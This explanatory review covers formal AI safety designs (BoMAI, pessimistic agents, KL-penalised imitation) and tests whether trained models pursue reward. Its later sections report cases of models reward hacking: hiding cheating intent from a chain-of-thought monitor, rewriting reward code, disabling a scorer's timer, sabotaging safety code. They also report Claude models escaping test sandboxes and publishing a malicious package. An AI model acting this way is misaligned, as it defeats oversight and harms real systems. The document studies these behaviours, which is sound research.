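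BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. To change anything outside its sealed room, it must first persuade the operator to leave, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so it would gain nothing from taking over the world. The design needs both the sealed room and the short horizon. If the agent had an internet connection, it could try to seize its reward before the episode ended, even if it cared about only that episode. If it cared about later episodes, it could send the operator out of the sealed room to prepare something that would benefit it in those episodes.

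Like Mentee, BoMAI explores by handing control to a human mentor, but it hands over whole episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove the same two guarantees for it: the probability that it hands over an episode falls to zero, and it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among BoMAI's hypotheses.

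Safety needs a further argument, because BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, and those beliefs could be wrong. Rewards from a finished episode stay in the computer's memory, where they can be changed. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the true one. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell.

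BoMAI's prior therefore penalises memory use. Each world model is a program with a limited tape during an episode and an unlimited one between episodes, and every extra cell on the limited tape multiplies the model's weight by a constant $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta=0.1$, needing 20 more cells divides a model's weight by $10^{20}$. A model can save cells by keeping the outside world frozen until the door opens, while a dangerous model, in which outside events affect the current reward, has to track those events during the episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more space than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one as $\beta$ approaches zero.

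Their evidence for the assumption is modest. On a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs, they looked for the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each task. Tasks described by two to four numbers needed 8 to 24 units in the widest layer, and two walking tasks described by 24 numbers needed 400 and 1,600. But this evidence comes from different tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus its surroundings.

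The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that because BoMAI never sees the outside world, it will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans out there. This is plausible, but the argument would not apply to a system that started with a lot of knowledge about the world.

BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the strongest case against an earlier answer. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten harm outside the room to get a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

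### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent in a sealed room can't do most of the work people might want it to do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that can act outside one. It selects its most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

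Suppose the pessimistic agent's top models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08, and $\beta$ is 0.95, so all three count. Doing the task is worth 0.7 in each. Tampering with the reward is worth 1 in the first two and 0 in the third, where people notice and switch the agent off. AIXI would average over the models and value tampering at 0.9 or more. The pessimistic agent values it at 0 and does the task.

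Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent has a mentor too. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The agent has the same two long-run guarantees as BoMAI.

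The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise it. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. The proof uses a second world that makes the same predictions as the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after, so no evidence from before $E$ can distinguish the two. The second world's weight relative to the true world's is $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of 0.

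Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same kind of imaginary punishment to keep AIXI following a bad policy. Cohen and Hutter use it for safety, and they don't need to know in advance which event they want to prevent. That event could be covering a camera for the first time, or any catastrophe the designers never thought of.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose that $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and that recognising $E$ adds 10 bits to a program, so that $c_E$ is about 1/1,000 under a prior based on program length. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, $\beta$ must be within $10^{-7}$ of 1. For an event that takes 100 bits to recognise, it must be within about $10^{-34}$ of 1. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the true world gains weight as evidence accumulates.

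The theorem also applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented cure unless the mentor takes the decisive step. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time. Nobody can run the agent with a broad class of models, because it has to find the most probable ones and plan for the worst of them.

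### Staying close to an imitator

A cheaper way to make an agent conservative is to penalise it for departing from a policy that people trust. Developers do this when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, using a model trained only to predict text as the reference. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\xi$ choosing a single action, it is

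$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}.$$

If the reference gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for an agent that is certain to take it is about 10 bits. If the reference gives the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference is usually an imitation of the trusted people. A careful imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. So even if the agent is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the people, the agent can still do something the people never would.

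Their main theorem shows how little this can cost the agent when the imitator is a Bayesian with Solomonoff's prior. Suppose that something unprecedented, $E$, has just happened after history $h$. For any target $v$ below the best achievable value, some policy is worth more than $v$ and has a total divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining life, of less than about

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

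$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the agent's goal, and $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. The third term accounts for a number used in the search for a good policy, and $d$ is a small constant. For each hypothesis about the trusted people, the proof constructs a rival hypothesis.

1. Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how they act. Construct $\nu'$, which acts exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it.
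2. The program for $\nu'$ is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
3. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio.
4. When $E$ happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the trusted people maximising reward from then on. An agent that does so pays at most about $\Delta$ bits in total.

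Step 2 carries only a small penalty under Solomonoff's prior, which penalizes a program's length but not its running time. Finding a nearly optimal policy may take an astronomical amount of computing, but the instruction to search for one is short, and so is a program that adds up the rewards. If $\Delta$ were 300 bits, an allowance of 0.01 bits per step would add up to enough for the switch within 30,000 steps.

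More training data hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so $K(E)$ rises, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A tight enough limit on the total divergence would still restrain the agent, but it would keep the agent from doing much better than the imitator. The theorem also describes an ideal imitator, and a trained network may not be biased towards short programs in the same way. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty, the agent did exploit the base model's tendency to give simple behaviour a non-negligible probability. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

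Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't exclude. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is intractable, and they had no way to test it.

### The proposals compared

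| Proposal | What it blocks | Key assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from a world model (Hibbard) | Faking the inputs | The designers' description matches the right part of the learned model | Two examples, no general proof |
| Reward as evidence (Everitt and Hutter) | Rigging the reward to make an easier goal look right | Predicted rewards match the prior over goals wherever the sensor is honest | Covers one action and one reward |
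| Today's reward function, ignoring later changes (Everitt and colleagues) | Rewriting the function or resisting its correction | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Needs a separate remedy for faked inputs, and doesn't guard against accidents |
| Boxed myopic agent (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter) | Seeking power outside the room | Dangerous world models need more memory than the true one | Guarantee holds only in the limit |
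| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Causing events without precedent | The true world is among the models, and $\beta$ is close enough to 1 | Blocks good firsts as well as bad ones; intractable |
| KL penalty towards an imitator | Actions the imitator thinks very unlikely | The imitator rules out what the trusted people would never do | A Bayesian imitator can't do so after a simple new event |

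## Do trained AI systems behave as the formalism predicts?

Like AIXI, all the agents in that comparison choose each action because they expect it to raise some number. Developers build today's AI systems differently, by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its outputs score well. The finished network may or may not pursue the score. If it doesn't, theorems about reward maximisers may not apply to it.

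### Reward as a multiplier

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a trained network without becoming what the network pursues. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models by reinforcement learning. Suppose the network takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then receives reward $R$. The simplest method of this kind changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

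$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Reward enters this update only as a multiplier, after the network has acted, so a network trained this way need not represent reward at all. AIXI, by contrast, chooses every action to maximise expected reward.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is detecting trash and steering the gripper as it does this, so the update triggered by the button strengthens those computations. The robot might later learn what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it, but the robot has no reason to seek that effect unless training has already strengthened computations aimed at reward.

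An early network might hit on the thought "putting trash away leads to reward", which training would then reinforce, but Turner argues that in a blue room it could just as well hit on "putting trash away leads to a blue wall". Similarly, training may select for networks that get reward, but selecting for one thing can produce a system that wants another, as the example of evolution showed. If the goal is the only red object in the training room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

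Cohen started from the same ambiguity between the reward and whatever comes with it, and reached the opposite conclusion. Cohen's agent is uncertain what its goal is and runs an experiment to find out, whereas Turner's network simply acts on whatever training has strengthened. A trash-collecting network that can foresee how pressing the button would change it will leave the button alone, because its successor would no longer collect trash. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function for the same reason.

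Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, which guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. The guarantee implies that a learner would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but it holds only if the learner explores enough to discover the drug, which a sensible agent won't do. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward, but doesn't think any real system trained by reinforcement learning converges to AIXI.

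### Replies to Turner

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, where the system learns a policy directly and doesn't plan with a model of the world. Critics point out that a system does pursue reward if it searches through plans and scores them by predicted reward, and they expect capable systems to plan because planning works better than acting without it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers typically use a pretrained predictor only as the starting point for a policy, which they then improve by model-free training. They don't use the predictor's forecasts to choose actions, as AIXI would.

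Pretraining creates a different problem for Turner's argument, which he mentioned in the original essay but didn't analyse. A language model is trained on a lot of text about reward and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It therefore already has computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen, which wasn't true of the trash robot. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default.

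Some trained models do reason about how a grader will score them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that planned in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, to make unit tests pass without solving the programming problem. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

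A chain of thought that mentions reward doesn't establish what the model's goal is. "This will get a higher reward" could express a final goal, but it could also be shorthand for doing the task well, or a phrase the model learned from texts about AI. Turner's definition suggests a better test. When a model can either get reward or do the task, but not both, a reward optimiser reliably chooses the reward.

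An Anthropic experiment comes close to that test. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its evaluation, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training can therefore produce reward tampering that nobody directly rewarded. But if AIXI had known what the code did, it would have tampered nearly every time unless it expected to be punished.

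### Approximations built by hand

Researchers have also built small agents that follow AIXI's equation as closely as a computer allows. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presented the best known, MC-AIXI-CTW. It relies on context tree weighting, a compression method in which each hypothesis is a tree that uses the last few bits of history to predict the next one, and smaller trees get more weight. There are about 210 billion binary trees with a depth of at most six, but a recursive formula averages over all of them with little computation. When the agent samples possible futures, it concentrates on the actions that look promising so far.

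The agent learned to exploit a rock-paper-scissors opponent that repeated rock after winning with it. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when catching them earns points. These results show that the equation can guide a working learner, but they reveal little about universal intelligence, because a tree that uses only a fixed number of past bits cannot express most computable rules.

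*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) runs several universal agents in a web browser, mostly in a 10-by-10 maze. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward three times in four. The Bayesian agent's model specifies how the maze works but not where the dispenser is. The agent plans six steps ahead using 600 sampled futures.

In one version of the maze, a special tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$. The agent searches for the dispenser as usual until it is within six steps of the tile, then heads straight for the tile and afterwards stops doing anything useful. This confirms the argument that a universal agent would take control of its reward, but only for an agent that is built to plan for reward and whose designer put the opportunity in the maze. The result also depends heavily on the agent's horizon, since a tile seven steps away had no effect.

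Aslanides also reproduced the dogmatic prior. The prior assigned a high probability to the squares next to the agent being traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, while it would lose 1 by waiting. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps.

Other runs departed from what the theory suggests. Thompson sampling, which has the better long-run guarantee, did worse than the Bayesian agent and never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps in 50 runs. It kept committing to one guess about the dispenser's location for a whole horizon, when a few steps on a tile would have been enough to reject it. More puzzlingly, two agents that sought unpredictable observations earned more reward than the agent that sought reward. They had a reason to stay at the dispenser once they found it, because it was the only source of noise in the maze, but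 a Bayes-optimal agent should still have earned at least as much reward on average. Aslanides considered a bug or a quirk of the planner, found neither explanation convincing, and left the result unexplained.

### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

Nobody has scaled these hand-built agents up to frontier AI. The stronger argument for linking the theory to current systems is that training a large network to predict varied data pushes it towards Solomonoff's predictor.

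The two-button example shows why this could happen. If 80 per cent of the training sequences come from a fair coin and 20 per cent from a program that prints only 1s, then 40 per cent of all the sequences are coin sequences that start with a 1, and 20 per cent are all 1s. Among the sequences that start with a 1, the next symbol is also a 1 in two thirds of cases, so a network that minimises its average log loss must predict a 1 with probability 2/3. Bayes' rule gave the same number for the left button, but the network reaches it without applying the rule explicitly. If the training sequences come from random programs on a universal machine, the same reasoning leads to the universal prior.

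In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs written in a tiny universal language. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and the outputs were up to 256 symbols long. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers sampled from a skewed distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the skew preserves universality as long as every program keeps some probability. In effect, it only changes which universal machine is used.

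The first test of whether networks learn Bayesian averages at all used simpler data, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it almost exactly (transformers are the type of network behind current language models). Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the output of the random programs, but the networks beat a loose bound derived from the programs themselves, and larger networks did better. Transformers trained on this output also did slightly better on other algorithmic tasks.

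However, the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Solomonoff's predictor improves as a sequence gets longer, so the theory predicts success here. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

They also suggest that language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples may be a sign of approximate Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) develops this account of pretraining. The DeepMind report on superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues combines the account with Self-AIXI and AIQI, agents that shift most of AIXI's work from planning to prediction. On this view, adding planning to a large pretrained predictor is enough to make it a general agent. The report leaves open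 how far current agent software or fine-tuning by reinforcement learning supplies that planning.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that predicting well doesn't make a model a universal predictor. A model can achieve a low log loss by capturing statistical regularities, without weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs. This objection is strong against claims about language models, because human text doesn't come from random programs. It is weaker against Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, which used training data generated by random programs, although even there a low loss doesn't show what the network computes.

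### Good on average, bad in rare cases

A trained network will at best come close to the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee survives. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the trained predictor, and let $\eta$ be the extra log loss, in bits, that $\rho$ incurs over whole sequences drawn from $\xi$. In an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w(\mu)$, the total squared error of $\rho$ is at most about

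$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)}+\frac{\eta}{w(\mu)}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error made while learning, and it grows only in proportion to the environment's complexity. The second doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Li and Teng prove that this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. But the extra error averaged over environments, weighted by their priors, is at most about $0.7\,\eta$.

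An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an environment always opens with a certain string, and that the environment's prior weight and the ideal predictor's probability for the string are both $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Let $\rho$ agree with the ideal predictor everywhere except after that string, where it treats the next 10,485 symbols as fair coin tosses. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and the string appears in about one in a million sequences, so the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits. But the string always appears in this environment, so if the environment is deterministic, $\rho$'s total error there is more than 5,000, compared with at most about 14 for the ideal predictor.

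A system can therefore have a good average score on many tasks and still make very poor predictions in an unusual one. Developers can reduce the problem for situations they know are important by adding them to the training data, but they can't do this for situations they haven't thought of. If they devote a tenth of the data to a family of tasks, the second term for that family becomes about $10\,\eta$, however rare the family was before.

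The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor. Switching to a machine whose programs are up to $c$ bits longer or shorter adds an error of order $c$ for the ideal predictor, but for an approximate one, Li and Teng's bound on the average extra error also includes a term of order $4^{c}\eta$. With $c=100$, this term is about $10^{60}\eta$, which makes the bound too large to be useful even when $\eta$ is tiny.

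No program can stay close to Solomonoff's predictor indefinitely. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation has any of the predictor's optimality properties. Li and Teng's bound leads to a similar conclusion, because for any computable predictor, a short program can run the predictor and always print the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor's total error in that environment is infinite, so by the bound $\eta$ must be infinite too. The comparison with real networks therefore makes sense only over sequences of a fixed length, and Li and Teng leave open whether their guarantees extend to sequences longer than those in training.

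### Competence at many goals requires a world model

*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a theorem that links theory and practice more firmly, because it doesn't depend on how developers built the agent. The theorem covers agents that accept goals as instructions, including goals that take many steps. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible at enough of these goals, its choices contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions. An observer can extract that model by asking the agent to choose between goals.

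Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot presses a button. An observer tells the robot that it will press the button 100 times and must first commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so it picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and switches when $k$ is about 70. From the switching point, the observer can estimate the probability to within about 0.01. With only ten presses the error could be about 0.1, so the observer can recover a more precise model from a robot that is competent at longer goals.

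The proof assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, and that the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. An agent that handles only one-step goals need not contain a model of its environment. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIQI, because AIQI pursues a single reward and takes no instructions.

The theorem supports part of AIXI's picture of an agent, because it shows that a generally capable agent must have learned how its world responds to actions, even if its designers gave it no explicit model. It doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to search for plans, or that it wants reward. Turner's trash robot, for example, could have an excellent world model and still not press the button.

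### Reward hacking in frontier models

Developers have seen many trained models exploit flaws in their scoring, a behavior called reward hacking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR attributes much of the difference to the model being able to see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one task, which asked for faster code, o3 searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered no in all ten attempts.

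Disabling the timer counts as tampering with the reward function's inputs under Everitt and colleagues' definition. But METR was testing a finished model, and the score didn't feed back into training or reach the model as reward. AIXI would have had no reason to disable the timer unless it expected a reward to follow. The behaviour fits Turner's account at least as well, since training had probably reinforced the habit of looking for ways to raise a score.

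MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) provide more direct evidence for Turner's view in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could cheat in those ways. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. For example, when they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

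Both versions used the same scoring and rewarded the same cheating, yet the two networks developed different dispositions. Knowing the reward function wasn't enough to predict what either network would do elsewhere. A theory of reward maximisers can't explain this difference, because both networks had the same reward to maximise.

### When the sandbox was not the boundary

In 2026 some AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving its Claude models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

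The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The prompts didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Four models were involved, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet on the 30th of its 1,881 actions. It eventually published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's chain of thought mostly described the internet as a simulation.

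In its July report, Anthropic took such statements at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind after further experiments. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly classified about 1 per cent that way. Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with small changes.

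| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that a server was real, just before the decision to upload | Noted that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11, but went outside the sandbox as often as before, about 45 per cent |
| Added one line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, though 22 per cent of reruns looked for a simulated way to do it |
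| Reminded it which systems were in scope, as the latest message | Stopped in 90 per cent of reruns |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 per cent |

The other models made different mistakes. A research model tested whether the internet it could access was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

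In these incidents, the testers assumed that the model's actions could reach only the exercise, but its physical connection extended much further. AIXI's formalism allows for this, since its prior includes worlds where a network port leads to the real internet. The designers' description of the environment was wrong, so any safety argument that relied on it failed. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, models broke out of a test environment that was in fact isolated, so even a correctly described boundary may not hold.

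The incidents give less support to the prediction that AI systems will pursue reward. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 resembled a reward maximiser in its narrow pursuit of the flag, and several times it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. But it mostly stopped when it was given a single line stating plainly that the host was real. The value of the flag hadn't changed, so an agent that cared only about the flag would have no reason to stop unless it expected a penalty.

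Mythos 5's beliefs don't fit the Bayesian ideal well. Suppose an ideal agent starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each piece of evidence it sees is twice as likely in the real world. After ten pieces, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the world is real. Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask about this, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it decided to upload the package, but in only about 15 per cent some 200 actions later. A Bayesian could defend this shift only by believing that the simulation was good enough to produce the same evidence as the real world, and the fresh copies didn't interpret the evidence that way.

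Meulemans and colleagues' theory of embedded agents offers one possible explanation, though Anthropic doesn't propose it. Like the agents in that theory, a language model predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its past actions can change its predictions about the world. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to being in a simulation and being in the real world, and predicts that it would upload a malicious package with probability 0.9 in a simulation and 0.1 in the real world. Once it has uploaded the package, the embedded update makes a simulation 90 per cent likely, so the harmful act becomes evidence that no harm is possible. This could explain why the scope reminder had less effect as the model's own actions accumulated after it, but so could a simpler tendency to continue whatever is already in the transcript. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training data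 and didn't find one.

The open connection can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a closed simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show what they would do if they were wrong.
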